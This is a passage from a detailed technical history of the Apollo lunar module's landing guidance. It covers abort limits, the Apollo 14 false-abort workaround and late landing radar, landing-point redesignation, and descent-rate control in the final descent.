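The crew and the controllers also watched two limits that the display did not prompt them about. At any altitude, a craft falling too fast could no longer stop its fall and climb away. Bennett describes how planners plotted this boundary as altitude against descent rate, allowing for human reaction time. They assumed four seconds of free fall while the crew acted for an abort on the upper stage's engine, and allowed 20 seconds for Houston to notify the crew for an abort on the descent engine.

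Klumpp's typical trajectory shows roughly how much height the craft would lose during these delays. At high gate, 2,231 metres (7,320 feet) up and falling at 44 m/s (144 feet per second), it would lose about 190 metres (620 feet) in four seconds of free fall. In 20 seconds at the same descent rate it would lose 880 metres (2,890 feet), which it could still do safely. At 150 metres (490 feet), descending at 5 m/s (16 feet per second), it would lose only about 33 metres (108 feet) in four seconds of free fall, but 20 seconds of steady descent would use 100 metres (330 feet), two-thirds of its remaining height.

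The planned path came near the limits only late in the descent, after the crew had time to look at the surface. By then, a warning from Houston could arrive too late. Radio signals took time to travel, and Nevins notes that Mission Control's communication system and computers delayed the data further. Controllers could follow a trend and tell the crew where it was leading, but the crew had to decide what to do.

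The crew could abort with either of two buttons, neither of which required confirmation. ABORT selected program P70, which used the descent engine to return. ABORT STAGE selected P71 and, through separate wiring, separated the stages and lit the ascent engine. According to Fjeld, the software checked for either signal every quarter of a second, as long as a single-bit flag in memory allowed aborts. The computer set this flag itself 0.2 seconds after the descent engine started.

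If the guidance equations failed to calculate the time to go, the computer displayed an alarm, stopped the craft's rotation and sent no more attitude or throttle commands. Eyles advised the crew to switch to P66 if the alarm persisted, or to abort if they could not switch.

During the descent, the crew used the backup computer to check the guidance computer. On Apollo 14, Edgar Mitchell, the lunar module pilot, compared the descent rates from the two computers and found them within 2.5 feet per second (0.8 m/s) of each other. Without radar data, the backup's altitude estimate drifted, and the crew had to correct it by hand. NASA's *Apollo 14 Mission Report* (1971) records one such correction, of 3,400 feet (1,040 m), at an altitude of 12,000 feet (3,660 m).

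### Apollo 14's false abort signal

Nearly four hours before Apollo 14's powered descent, controllers saw in the telemetry that the guidance computer was receiving an abort command, although nobody had pressed the abort button. Haise asked Mitchell to tap the panel around the button, and the signal changed while he was tapping, according to the exchange printed in Astronomy's *Apollo 14*. The abort command came back three more times.

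The most probable cause was a loose piece of metal inside the sealed switch. X-rays of similar switches later showed slivers up to 0.03 inches (0.8 mm) long. The signal had no effect before the descent, but if it appeared after ignition, the computer would switch to P70 and steer the lander back to orbit.

Eyles had written the code that monitored the abort button, and he now had to bypass it. The crew could clear the flag that allowed aborts, but the computer would set it again just after ignition. They would then need several seconds to clear it by keyboard, and a false signal in that time would end the landing. Eyles instead used a check that the software made before starting an abort. It read the program number from memory to see whether an abort program was already running. If the crew changed that number to 71, the number of an abort program, the software would ignore the button while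 P63 kept running.

A simulator at MIT that included a real guidance computer revealed a side effect of the idea. Drake (1971), in *LM Hybrid Simulator Support of The Apollo 14 Mission*, reports that the button had no effect in the first run, as intended. But the ignition software read the same number, and because that number was not 63, the software never recorded throttle-up. Guidance did not start, and the simulated craft stayed in its ignition attitude until it crashed. The team added a step to fix this, and the craft landed in the next run. Testing finished about 20 minutes before the real ignition.

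The procedure the crew used went as follows:

1. About four minutes before ignition, Mitchell replaced the program number with 71.
2. The engine lit automatically. About 26 seconds later, Shepard pushed the throttle handle to full, because the computer would no longer do so.
3. Mitchell set the flag for throttle-up, and guidance took over the steering about 42 seconds after ignition.
4. He cleared the flag that allowed aborts.
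5. He changed the program number back to 63. With any other number there, the computer would have corrected its altitude by 35 per cent of DELTAH each time, even high up.
6. Shepard returned the handle to minimum and left the throttle to the computer.

Eyles, in *In Their Own Words*, counts 61 keystrokes. Mitchell made most of them while the engine was firing, writing directly into the computer's memory. In later instructions for such procedures, NASA warned that one wrong digit could make the computer's operation indeterminate.

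The workaround saved the landing but disabled the quickest way to abort it. NASA states that the primary system lost its ability to abort and that the crew would have had to use the backup. Fjeld gives a sequence of about 16 keystrokes that would have allowed aborts on the primary system again, so the crew could perhaps have restored this ability if they had time to type them. The backup worked throughout the descent. It failed about 36 hours after the landing, during the rendezvous in lunar orbit, when the crew no longer needed it.

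For Apollo 15, the programmers added an option to make the guidance computer ignore the ABORT and ABORT STAGE buttons. *Impact of PCR 1107 (Abort Bit Backup) on Apollo 15 Abort Procedures* (Schulenberg and Weissman, 1971) describes how the crew would abort with this option in use. They would press the button, which still alerted the backup computer and, in the case of ABORT STAGE, separated the stages. They would then select the abort program, P70 or P71, on the keyboard. This would take at least four or five seconds, compared with about 0.3 seconds when the computer responded to the button.

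The two engineers also simulated a 30-second delay after ABORT STAGE, during which the computer kept running a landing program even though the lower stage had separated. In P63 and P64, the upper stage turned a few degrees and continued the landing more or less normally. In P66 it rose, because its fixed-thrust engine produced about twice the thrust the program commanded. The craft stayed under control in all three runs. Very early aborts still had to be tested.

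### Apollo 14's late radar

Another fault had occurred before Mitchell began typing: the landing radar, which had two scales, had switched to the one meant for use near the ground. On this scale it could not measure a range beyond 3,500 feet (1,070 m) or a velocity from higher than about 4,600 feet (1,400 m). The crew did not know this and expected usable data by about 30,000 feet (9,140 m), but the two warning lights stayed on.

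The delay mattered because a mission rule required an abort if the radar had not come in by a set altitude. Mitchell later recalled that altitude as 10,000 feet (3,050 m), and collectSPACE gives the same figure. The computer would have kept flying towards its targets without the radar, so people would have had to stop the descent.

A little over six minutes after ignition, Haise asked the crew to cycle the radar's circuit breaker. Shepard pulled it out and pushed it in again, which reset the radar to its long-range scale. About 20 seconds later, at 22,486 feet (6,850 m), the radar locked on. Shepard keyed verb 57 and asked Houston how the data looked. Mitchell added, "Can we Accept?" Haise said yes, and Shepard pressed PROCEED. According to the altitudes in the transcript, the craft passed 10,000 feet a little over a minute later.

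The wait for approval kept the computer from using a faulty early reading. According to NASA, the radar's first reading was about 13,000 feet (3,960 m) longer than the distance calculated from the trajectory, most likely because the radar had picked up an echo through the side of its beam. Several seconds later, the reading dropped from 32,000 to 25,000 feet (9,750 to 7,620 m), and after that it agreed well with the trajectory. The crew enabled the altitude corrections about 23 seconds after lock-on. A reading that was too long would have made the craft seem too high, and errors in that direction could send it into a steep dive.

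According to the times in the mission report, the radar changed scale 39 seconds before the crew began loading the abort workaround. This contradicts Mitchell's belief, which Jones repeats, that the workaround had caused the radar fault. NASA's engineers traced the change to operating the radar beyond its design limits. Its receiver was searching at maximum sensitivity for an echo from too far away, and in a test under the same conditions, a brief burst of noise switched the scale. The engineers changed the wiring on later craft to keep the radar on its long-range scale until high gate.

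Because the landing radar locked on late, Shepard didn't have time to try out manual steering after throttle-down as he had planned, and he entered the approach phase without that practice.

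## Moving the landing point without taking over

During the approach phase, the commander could change the landing site while the computer kept flying. Engineers called this redesignation. Each time he pushed the attitude controller forwards, backwards, left or right and let it return to the centre, the computer moved its target a short way across the ground.

### Sighting and clicking

Klumpp compares redesignation to steering a car, a series of small corrections made while watching where the vehicle is heading. One round went as follows:

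1. The computer turned the craft about its thrust axis until the scale on the commander's window lay over the current target. It displayed the angle at which to look.
2. The lunar module pilot read the angle aloud.
3. The commander lined up the scales on the inner and outer panes, which put his eye in the right place, and looked past the mark for that angle to the spot where the craft would land if he did nothing.
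4. If he preferred another spot, he clicked the stick towards it.
5. On its next pass, guidance aimed at the new point, and the craft changed its tilt and thrust.

The commander then had to wait for the craft to settle, hear the new angle and look again. He could repeat these steps as often as time allowed, and Conrad made several redesignations on Apollo 12.

The angle was measured downwards from straight ahead, and Hackler and colleagues describe a scale with a mark every 2 degrees. There was no number for left and right because the computer kept the scale pointed at the target, which made the sideways angle always zero. To move the landing point sideways, the commander had to judge by eye how many clicks would bring the scale over to the spot he wanted.

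He also had an awkward view of the landing site. On the trajectory that Hackler and colleagues studied, the site appeared in the lowest 5 or 6 degrees of the window, about 60 degrees below straight ahead. The flight instruments were much higher, so he had to keep looking back and forth between them and the ground, and his eyes took time to refocus with each glance.

### The case for sharing the job

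In his 1966 paper, Klumpp proposed that a person pick the landing point and the computer find an efficient way to get there. He mentioned "the obvious desire of any man to control his craft" and then gave three other reasons.

The commander had to check that the path was safe. Klumpp expected him to have trouble judging height by eye, but thought he could judge how soon the craft would hit the ground at its current rate of descent. If a hill stood in the way, he could steer around it.

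A mission might also have to land at a particular object, such as a crater or a Surveyor probe that had landed earlier. The commander could recognise the object and steer to it even if the computer's estimate of position was wrong.

The third reason was lighting. With the Sun directly behind the craft, the crew could see much more detail 20 or 30 degrees to the side of their path than straight ahead. A turn near the end would let them approach from a better direction, and Klumpp thought a turn that late would use little fuel. Cheatham and Bennett left this dog-leg out of the planned trajectory to keep it simple, but they expected a pilot to be able to fly one by hand if he needed it.

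The commander could also have flown to a new site by hand, and Hackler and colleagues report that pilots managed this in simulations. NASA still expected crews to change sites with the automatic method, in which the pilot moved the target and the computer flew the landing, because the pilot was good at judging terrain and the computer could correct the trajectory quickly. One drawback in the simulations was that the craft travelled faster and braked harder with this method than pilots usually chose to when they flew by hand, though its speeds stayed within the range in which a pilot could take over.

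### How the computer moved the target

A commander could click between guidance passes, so each click interrupted the computer just long enough to change one of two counters, one for left and right and the other for near and far. At the next pass, the computer read both counters, reset them to zero and worked out the new target.

It started with the line of sight, a vector one unit long pointing from the craft to the current target. In the 1971 version, the computer turned this line by 1 degree per click:

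L′ = L + 0.01745 (aY + eY × L)

where

- L is the old line of sight and L′ the new one;
- Y is a vector one unit long pointing out of the craft's right side;
- a is the number of clicks to the right, minus those to the left;
- e is the number of clicks forwards, minus those backwards;
- 0.01745 is 1 degree in radians.

The vector Y × L is perpendicular to both Y and L, so adding a little of it tilts the line of sight up, towards more distant ground.

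Next, the computer found where the new line met the surface. It had no map of the terrain, so it placed the new target where the line reached the same distance from the Moon's centre as the old target. Because a line of sight above the horizon would never have met the ground, the computer kept the line at least about 1.1 degrees below horizontal.

Last, the computer rebuilt its coordinate frame with the origin at the new site, one axis pointing straight up, and another pointing forwards in the vertical plane that contained the line of sight. The target values for the end of the approach, such as height and descent rate, stayed the same in this frame, so the craft would arrive over the new site just as it would have over the old one. Planners therefore did not have to store a separate set of targets for every place the commander might choose.

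In 1966, Klumpp planned for the computer to turn the frame to the direction in which the sideways jerk fell to zero at the target, which would keep the craft from weaving left and right on its way. Engineers later found that pointing the frame along the line of sight used less propellant after a sideways change in the landing point, so P64 did that, while P63 kept the older method.

The clicks moved the target relative to the craft's own axes, not directions on the ground. Eyles warned crews that if the craft was rolled or yawed, a click to the side could also move the target nearer or farther, and a click forwards could also move it sideways.

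### How far one click moved the target

A 1-degree step moved the landing point much farther when the craft was high up. In Klumpp's typical trajectory, the craft at high gate is 2,231 metres (7,320 feet) up and 7,500 metres (24,600 feet) short of the site. The line of sight to the site slopes down at 16.6 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 2,231/7,500. One click forwards reduces the angle to 15.6 degrees. The line then meets level ground 2,231/tan 15.6°, or about 8,010 metres, ahead of the craft, so the target has moved about 510 metres (1,670 feet).

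A sideways click swings the line of sight across the ground instead of along it. At a straight-line distance of 7,825 metres (25,700 feet) from the target, a 1-degree swing moves the landing point only 137 metres (450 feet).

For a point near 500 feet, Cheatham and Bennett's plan puts the craft 1,200 feet (366 m) short of the site. The table gives the results for both positions, assuming level ground and a craft not rolled to one side.

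| Position | Angle of the line of sight below horizontal | One click forwards | One click backwards | One click sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gate, 2,231 m (7,320 ft) up | 16.6° | 510 m (1,670 ft) | 450 m (1,480 ft) | 137 m (450 ft) |
| 500 ft (152 m) up | 22.6° | 19 m (62 ft) | 17 m (57 ft) | 7 m (23 ft) |

At high gate, the smallest forward move a commander could have made to the target was about a third of a mile. By an altitude of 500 feet, one click was enough to avoid a small crater.

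The 1-degree step comes from Klumpp's 1971 account. Three earlier descriptions, by Klumpp in 1966, by Cheatham and Bennett, and by Hackler and colleagues in 1968, give half a degree forwards or backwards and 2 degrees sideways. Klumpp called these values tentative and based them on simulations. On a shallow approach, they make one click move the target nearly the same distance in either direction. From the same high gate, half a degree forwards moves it about 250 metres (810 feet) and 2 degrees sideways moves it about 270 metres (900 feet). With equal angles, a forward click moves it almost four times as far as a sideways one. The step changed between 1968 and 1971, and Apollo 11 may still have flown with the older values.

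Klumpp fixed the step as an angle so that a click would look the same to the commander at any range. The fixed angle also kept the craft's response mild, because each click moved the target a shorter distance as the craft got closer. Under the guidance equation, moving the target 137 metres sideways with 156 seconds to go requires a sideways acceleration of 12 × 137/156², or 0.07 m/s² (0.2 ft/s²), and a lean of less than 2 degrees. Moving it the same distance with 50 seconds to go, roughly the time left at 500 feet, would require almost ten times the acceleration and a lean of about 20 degrees. At that height, however, one click moves the target only 7 metres, so the craft again leans less than 2 degrees.

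Clicks forwards and backwards also changed the commander's view. In the worked example from high gate, the craft leans back 29 degrees and the site is 16.6 degrees below horizontal, so the commander looks about 46 degrees down from straight ahead to see it. After one click forwards, the craft can brake less, so it leans back only about 26 degrees and the angle on the display falls to 42. After one click backwards, it has to lean back about 32 degrees, and the angle rises to 50. Each 1-degree click shifts the target about 4 degrees in the window once the craft has responded. The commander could see no lower than 65 degrees, so he had much more freedom to land long than to land short.

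### Guards against unwanted clicks

In Luminary 1D, the commander could redesignate only with the mode switch in automatic, because in attitude hold the same stick turned the craft.

In that version, the crew also had to press PROCEED when the approach display began to flash at high gate. Until someone did, knocking the stick did not move the target. Once the crew enabled redesignation, the computer could not distinguish a deliberate click from an accidental one, and Armstrong moved the target by accident on Apollo 11.

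The computer counted a click only when the stick returned to centre. Eyles explains this as a precaution against software restarts, in which the computer cleared its queue of work and resumed the essential jobs from saved points. If the computer had counted a push while the stick was still out, several restarts in quick succession could have made it count the same push repeatedly and move the target a long way.

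But counting a click when the stick returned to centre created a smaller hazard. The stick had springs, so if the commander let go, it could swing past the centre and the computer might count a click in the wrong direction. Eyles told crews not to let it snap back.

The computer also stopped accepting clicks near the end of the approach. Klumpp's 1966 design put the cut-off about 15 seconds before the end of the phase. In the 1971 version, redesignation lasted until P64 ended, 10 seconds short of its target point. After that, the craft was almost over the site, and the final-descent program controlled only its velocity, so there was no target position left to move. Engineers also proposed a designator for the final descent, however.

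### How far the commander could go

Klumpp's 1966 paper sketches the area that a commander should be able to reach from about 8,600 feet (2,620 m), with the planned site four times that distance ahead. The area is an ellipse that extends about 5,400 feet (1,640 m) to either side. All of it lies beyond the planned site, because the planned path kept that site barely high enough in the window to be seen, and a nearer site would have dropped out of view.

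Within the ellipse, the craft was not to pitch back more than 50 degrees or bank more than 30, and no change was to put the new site out of the commander's view. These guarantees held only if the commander finished any large correction in the first 15 seconds of the approach. He could still make changes later, but he was responsible for keeping them small enough. Klumpp stressed that the numbers were arbitrary and unofficial, and used them to show that the equations could meet a specification of this kind.

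Cheatham and Bennett measured the reachable area by the propellant needed to reach it. From a height of 8,000 feet (2,440 m), a velocity change of 100 feet per second (30 m/s) would take the craft about 8,000 feet beyond the planned site or about 10,000 feet (3,050 m) to either side. Hovering for 19 seconds would have used the same amount of propellant. Hackler and colleagues, using a different trajectory, found that a velocity change of 100 feet per second extended the range by 7,000 feet (2,130 m) from a height of 10,000 feet, but by only 5,000 feet (1,520 m) from a height of 5,000 feet. Each extra foot therefore required about 40 per cent more velocity change at the lower height.

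Moving the landing point earlier in the descent took less propellant, but this option was mostly theoretical. Hackler and colleagues thought a crew would hardly have had time to look at the ground by 10,000 feet, and they did not expect redesignations above about 5,000 feet. Planners therefore set aside enough propellant to move the target 3,000 feet (910 m) farther downrange from that height. This required a velocity change of 45 feet per second (14 m/s), equivalent to about eight seconds of hovering. They allowed another 15 feet per second (5 m/s) for small adjustments.

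From the commander's position, these distances looked small. On a 14-degree approach, moving the target 3,000 feet farther from a height of 5,000 feet raised the line of sight by less than 2 degrees. Even the limit for 100 feet per second lay only 3 or 4 degrees above the original site in the window. He could easily have picked a spot that looked close but took too much propellant to reach, and no display showed him how much propellant each click would use. Cheatham and Bennett noted that the computer was already heavily loaded during the approach, so they suggested a rule of thumb instead, a set number of clicks that the commander could use without endangering the landing.

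The view from the window limited how much nearer the crew could move the landing point. Cheatham and Bennett calculated the effect of moving the target 3,000 feet nearer from a height of 5,000 feet, when the planned site was about 55 to 60 degrees below straight ahead. As the craft pitched back to slow down, the new site would drop to about 70 degrees, below the edge of the window, and come back into view only briefly. They advised moving the target no more than about 2,000 feet (610 m) nearer from that height, and proportionally less from lower down. A target 3,000 feet farther on would stay comfortably in view, at 45 to 55 degrees.

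Klumpp later found a way to use less propellant when the landing point was moved forward or backward. For the time to go, his method used the time at which a craft on the reference path would have been at the present distance from the target, rather than calculating it from the stored jerk. Engineers tested the method extensively, but it came too late for the onboard program.

### Why the mark could point to the wrong place

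An error in the computer's horizontal position had little effect on redesignation. If the computer's estimate was a mile too far along the track, the craft would be heading for a point a mile short of the intended site. The window scale would still show that point correctly, because the computer calculated both the path and the angle from the same estimate. The commander could see that he was heading for the wrong place and click towards the right one. The new target's position relative to the craft came from his line of sight, so the navigation error barely affected it.

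An error in height was worse, because the computer needed the height to calculate the angle. Cheatham and Bennett give the example of ground under the craft that is 100 feet (30 m) higher than the landing site. The radar then makes the craft's height above the site seem 100 feet too small, so the displayed angle is too shallow. On a 14-degree approach, the commander looks at a spot about 400 feet (120 m) beyond the one where the craft is heading. A height error does not affect the sideways direction.

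The error would also make the indicated spot drift. As the craft reached ground at the same height as the site, the radar would correct the height estimate, and the spot would move back towards the true one without anyone touching the stick. A commander who had already clicked to correct the first reading would have to undo the change. Even if the height error stayed the same, its effect would shrink as the line of sight grew steeper. At the 22.6-degree angle of the 500-foot example, 100 feet of height error misplaces the spot by 240 feet (73 m).

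An error in the computer's velocity estimate causes a slower drift. If the estimated forward speed is wrong by 2 feet per second (0.6 m/s), the indicated spot moves 120 feet (37 m) across the ground in a minute. The radar's velocity measurements helped keep this error small.

Other errors came from the angle itself. Technicians might have mounted the window scale slightly out of line, the platform that served as the computer's reference might be tilted, or the commander might not hold his head in quite the right place. The two scales were only 2.5 cm (1 inch) apart, so if he saw them as aligned when they were 0.2 mm out, his line of sight would be off by almost half a degree. Cheatham and Bennett cite preliminary tests in which alignment and sighting errors were around half a degree. An error that size would misplace a target by about 800 feet (240 m) if the commander chose it from 5,000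 to 8,000 feet up, but about 100 feet (30 m) from 1,000 feet or lower.

The commander therefore had to weigh fuel against accuracy when deciding when to move the landing point. A large change took less fuel from high up, where he could aim least accurately and see the least detail. Close to the ground he could place the target within a few metres, but by then he had only enough fuel to move it a short way.

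## Control of attitude and throttle in the final descent

At roughly 500 feet (150 m), each commander switched to P66, the rate-of-descent mode, in which he steered and chose the descent speed while the computer set the thrust. On Apollo 11 and 12, the commander entered P66 by setting the mode switch to attitude hold and then clicking the rate-of-descent switch.

Once the commander entered P66, he could not go back to the automatic programs. Ragsdale notes that he could not return to P65, the automatic final descent, and Eyles says the same of P63 and P64 in his guide to the Apollo 14 software. A commander who took over at 500 feet therefore gave up automatic guidance to a chosen landing point for the rest of the descent. He could also take over the throttle by switching to P67, the fully manual program. NASA's checklist for the Apollo 12 crew gives steps for switching from P66 to P67 and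 back.

### Leaning to move

While the engine supports the craft's weight, a tilt of θ degrees accelerates the craft horizontally at g tan θ, where g is lunar gravity, 1.62 m/s². At 11 degrees this is 0.31 m/s², or about one foot per second every second.

When the commander released the stick, the autopilot held the craft's lean, so the craft kept accelerating. To stop over a spot, he had to lean the craft the other way well before reaching it, then bring it upright as it slowed to a stop. Hackler and colleagues planned for him to take control 1,200 feet (366 m) short of the site, moving forward at 60 feet per second (18 m/s), and to lean the craft back 10 to 15 degrees. At a steady 15 degrees, it would take 42 seconds and about 1,260 feet (385 m) to stop, roughly the distance he had.

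### How the computer held the descent rate

Once a second, twice as often as it ran the rest of the guidance, the computer calculated the thrust it needed:

A = ((v − v꜀)/1.5 + g) / cos θ

where

- A is the thrust divided by the craft's mass;
- v is the present downward speed, and v꜀ is the downward speed the commander has asked for;
- 1.5 is a time in seconds that sets how quickly the computer corrects an error;
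- θ is the angle between the craft's long axis and the vertical.

The first term removes the error in speed and the second supports the craft's weight. Dividing by cos θ makes up for the thrust that pushes sideways when the craft leans. Klumpp gives this law for the 1971 software. *Linear Stability Analysis of LM Rate-of-Descent Guidance Equations* (Sorensen, 1970), a study by the NASA contractor Bellcomm, lists the same 1.5 seconds for Apollo 11 and 12.

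Suppose the craft leans 11 degrees and descends steadily at 5 feet per second (1.5 m/s), and the commander clicks once to slow it to 4 (1.2 m/s). Before the click there is no error, so A is 1.62/0.982, or 1.65 m/s². On the next pass the error is 0.305 m/s, and

A = (0.305/1.5 + 1.62)/0.982 = 1.86 m/s²

For a craft of 7,420 kg (16,360 pounds), about the mass late in the Apollo 12 descent, the engine has to produce about 12.5 per cent more thrust. One second of this removes two-thirds of the error, so the computer commands a smaller increase on its next pass. These figures leave out the fraction of a second that the computer and engine took to react.

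| Seconds after the click | Speed still to lose | Thrust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 ft/s (0.30 m/s) | 3,100 lb (13,800 N) |
| 1 | 0.33 ft/s (0.10 m/s) | 2,870 lb (12,800 N) |
| 2 | 0.11 ft/s (0.03 m/s) | 2,790 lb (12,400 N) |
| 3 | 0.04 ft/s (0.01 m/s) | 2,770 lb (12,300 N) |

The thrust then settles at about 2,750 pounds (12,200 N), where it started.

The same control law also adjusted the thrust when the lander tilted, without the crew having to click the rate-of-descent switch. Holding the same descent rate takes 2 per cent more thrust at 11 degrees from upright than when upright, and 15 per cent more at 30 degrees.

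### P65 and P67

If the commander had let P64 run to completion on Apollo 11 and 12, P65 would have taken over, stopped the craft's horizontal motion and lowered it at 3 feet per second (0.9 m/s). Because P65 controlled only velocity, it did not correct for any distance the craft drifted while slowing down, and it would not have avoided a boulder underneath.

P65 still left the final steps of the landing to the crew. When the blue contact light came on, the Apollo 12 checklist called for them to set the mode switch to attitude hold, press the engine stop button and press PROCEED. Eyles explains the switch to attitude hold in his guide to Luminary 1C, the Apollo 13 software. P65 kept issuing attitude commands after touchdown, so the thrusters could keep firing while the craft was on the ground. Pressing PROCEED alone would have stopped them for at most two seconds.

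In P67 the commander both steered and controlled the throttle. Before he set the throttle switch to manual, he pushed the handle up until the thrust indicator showed that the computer's command had dropped to 10 per cent, which meant that he was already setting the thrust with the handle. To return to P66, he set the switch to automatic and eased the handle back while keeping the thrust constant.

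Ragsdale writes that NASA abandoned P67 before Apollo 11 because simulations showed that it gave the pilot too much work. The Apollo 12 checklist still included it, so NASA may have given it up as a planned way to land while keeping it for emergencies.

### What pilots could do in simulators

NASA began studying these tasks in the early 1960s, when it had no craft that could perform them. Hackler and colleagues describe fixed cockpits connected to computers that solved the equations of motion. The early ones showed the pilot his position on an oscilloscope, and later ones gave him an image of the surface through the window. NASA checked some of the results on the Lunar Landing Research Vehicle, a free-flying test craft, and on a landing research rig at its Langley centre in Virginia.

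Researchers first had to find out how quickly the craft should turn. They compared the highest rotation rate the stick could command with the time taken to reach it, and pilots were satisfied over a wide range. Attitude hold made the job easier because the pilot did not have to keep correcting small drifts. It worked well while the thrusters could change the rotation rate by about 10 degrees per second every second. But as the design developed, the craft became harder to turn and began to swing past the attitude the pilot wanted when he released the stick.

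The engineers dealt with the overshoot in the digital autopilot. After the pilot released the stick, the autopilot waited until the rotation had slowed to 1 degree per second before it fixed the attitude to hold. They left this delay out of the backup control system to keep its circuits simple, so a pilot on the backup would have had to accept the overshoot or abort. Handling was good with thrusters firing in two pairs but only marginally satisfactory with one pair.

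Pilots in a contractor's simulator tried engines with different minimum thrusts and throttle ranges, and throttle handles of different sensitivity. If the handle was too sensitive, they could not set a precise descent rate, and if it was too sluggish, they had to make large movements. They were satisfied when the minimum thrust was no more than about 0.7 of the craft's weight on the Moon, the maximum was three to six times the minimum, and an inch (2.5 cm) of handle travel changed the acceleration by 1 to 2 feet per second squared (0.3 to 0.6 m/s²).

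The braking phase needed far more thrust than this range allowed, since the craft was about twice as heavy at the start. The designers therefore put a soft stop partway along the handle's travel. Below the stop, moving the handle an inch changed the acceleration by about 1.2 feet per second squared (0.37 m/s²), and the minimum thrust was 0.44 of the craft's weight. Above the stop, the handle was much more sensitive, but normal landings did not use that part of its travel.

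To copy the single click in the example above, a commander flying in P67 would have had to push the handle up by a little over half an inch (1.4 cm) and bring it nearly all the way back within three seconds, while steering with his other hand. He would also have had to correct the thrust each time he changed the lean. Pilots could be satisfied with the handle and still find the whole job hard, and Eyles calls P67 difficult to fly.

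A later simulation in Houston tested the last moments before touchdown, with pilots using the rate-of-descent mode. Hackler and colleagues estimated the ranges that would contain 95 per cent of landings and compared them with what the craft was built to withstand:

| At touchdown | Range for 95% of simulated landings | Design limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | 4.9 to 6.9 ft/s (1.5 to 2.1 m/s) | 10 ft/s (3.0 m/s), with no horizontal speed |
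| Forward or backward speed | up to 1.4 ft/s (0.4 m/s) | 4 ft/s (1.2 m/s) in any horizontal direction, if vertical speed is 7 ft/s (2.1 m/s) or less |
| Sideways speed | up to 1.5 ft/s (0.5 m/s) | as for forward speed |
| Pitch | up to 2.4° | 6° |
| Roll | up to 3.4° | 6° |

The simulated instruments showed almost perfect velocities, so the researchers added the expected radar errors to the results afterwards. With these errors included, in 99 per cent of cases the horizontal speed stayed below 3 feet per second (0.9 m/s) and the vertical speed stayed between 4.5 and 8 feet per second (1.4 and 2.4 m/s). The researchers warned that these figures might be slightly optimistic. Based on earlier simulations, they expected vertical speeds to vary more if the pilot had to control the throttle directly through the backup system, which had no rate-of-descent mode.

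NASA also used a helicopter to test how well a pilot could stop drifting by eye. This mattered because, if the landing radar failed, he could bring the craft to a standstill over the ground and have the computer correct its velocity estimate to match. The pilots did it accurately in about 15 seconds, but much less well from 200 feet (61 m). They had a better view than the lunar module offered and flew over familiar ground in Texas, but in a 15-knot (28 km/h) crosswind. The researchers could not say whether a commander near the lunar surface would see it well enough to do the same.

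### What an automatic landing meant after Apollo 12

Before Luminary 1C removed P67, setting the throttle switch to manual changed the program to P67. Afterward, the switch changed only who controlled the engine. Eyles told crews that P67 was "only gone in name", since attitude hold with manual throttle gave the same result in any of the remaining programs.

The change also let the commander reverse the P66 division of work in P63 or P64, controlling the thrust by hand while the computer steered. A new display, noun 92, showed him the thrust that guidance required as a percentage of the engine's rating. This method offered a backup if the automatic throttle failed, but it was risky. If he supplied too much thrust, guidance might turn the craft so that the engine pushed it downwards. Eyles warned that if the throttle did not come down within about 40 seconds of the proper time in the braking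 phase, the craft would pitch upside down. He later wrote in his 2004 paper that he did not know whether any crew had practised flying with manual throttle and automatic steering.

For Apollo 14, Luminary 1D removed P65 and gave P66 two forms. P66 Manual was the old P66. In P66 Auto, the computer also controlled the attitude and used it to stop the craft's horizontal motion, while the commander still set the descent rate with his switch. P66 Auto started automatically when P64 ended at about 100 feet, or whenever the commander set the mode switch back to automatic in P66 Manual. He could change between the two as often as he liked.

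| Software | Programs for the final descent | Automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 and 12 | P65, P66, P67 | P65 steered and descended at a fixed 3 ft/s (0.9 m/s). A commander who chose P66 could not return to it. |
| Luminary 1C, Apollo 13 (no landing) | P65, P66 | As on Apollo 11 and 12. |
| Luminary 1D and later, Apollo 14 to 17 | P66 Auto, P66 Manual | The computer steered and held whatever descent rate the commander set. He could enter and leave this mode at will. |

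If nobody touched the switch, the later software kept the descent rate the craft had when P66 began. In Klumpp's typical descent, P64 ended at 1 m/s (3.3 feet per second), so the craft could still have landed without anyone using the switch, at nearly the speed P65 would have used.

Klumpp gives dust as the reason for having the computer stop the drift. The engine's exhaust blew a sheet of it outwards in all directions, as Conrad found on Apollo 12, and a pilot could not judge his motion against a surface he could not see. In P66 Auto the computer calculated a horizontal acceleration every two seconds:

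a = −u/5 − 0.4a′

Here u is the drift in metres per second and a′ is the acceleration the computer commanded on the previous pass. The second term damped the response, because the craft needed time to lean. For a drift of 3 feet per second (0.9 m/s) and no earlier command, the equation gives 0.18 m/s² (0.6 ft/s²), which requires a lean of about 6 degrees. The computer never commanded a lean of more than 20 degrees. It also treated the vertical part of the thrust as always equal to lunar gravity, so that a click on the descent switch would not disturb the lean.

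P66 Auto could stop the craft but could not aim it at a chosen spot. Even tilted to its 20-degree limit, a craft moving at 60 feet per second would need at least half a minute and more than 900 feet (280 m) to stop, and the commander would have had to guess where it would end up.

John Young suggested having the computer predict where the craft would come to a hover if the commander switched to automatic at that instant. It would display an angle marking the spot on the window scale, as in P64. The prediction was useful only if the computer reacted to the switch at once, and a delay of one or two seconds was too long. Eyles and his colleagues wrote a version that checked the switch every quarter of a second and immediately issued new attitude and throttle commands. It also responded faster to clicks.

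Astronauts or other pilots flew the software change in the simulator at Cape Canaveral, which had detailed models of the terrain outside the windows. Eyles reports that it made very precise landings possible, though he gives no distances and was describing his own work. The change never flew on a mission because NASA had by then decided that Apollo 17 would be the last landing, and the board that approved software changes did not want a major one with so few flights left.

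### Throttle swings on Apollo 11 and 12

On the first two landings the computer held the descent rate much less smoothly than the equation implies. After Apollo 12, Clint Tillman of Grumman noticed the thrust swinging by about 5 per cent in simulations of the final descent. He then checked the telemetry from both flights and, according to Eyles, found swings of about 25 per cent from peak to peak. On a graph the swings looked like the top of a castle wall, so engineers called the problem throttle castellation.

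Other measurements differ somewhat. Schindwolf's Grumman memo, *Rate of Descent (ROD) Mode Stability and Performance Analysis* (1970), puts the largest swings on Apollo 12 at 2,500 pounds (11,100 N), nearly the thrust needed to hover. Sorensen gives 2,000 pounds (8,900 N) for the commanded thrust and notes that the commands kept swinging after the crew shut off the engine. For Apollo 11, Lorenzo von Matterhorn's rocketry forum thread, *Various Apollo stuff*, quotes swings of about 15 per cent around an average throttle setting of 26 per cent.

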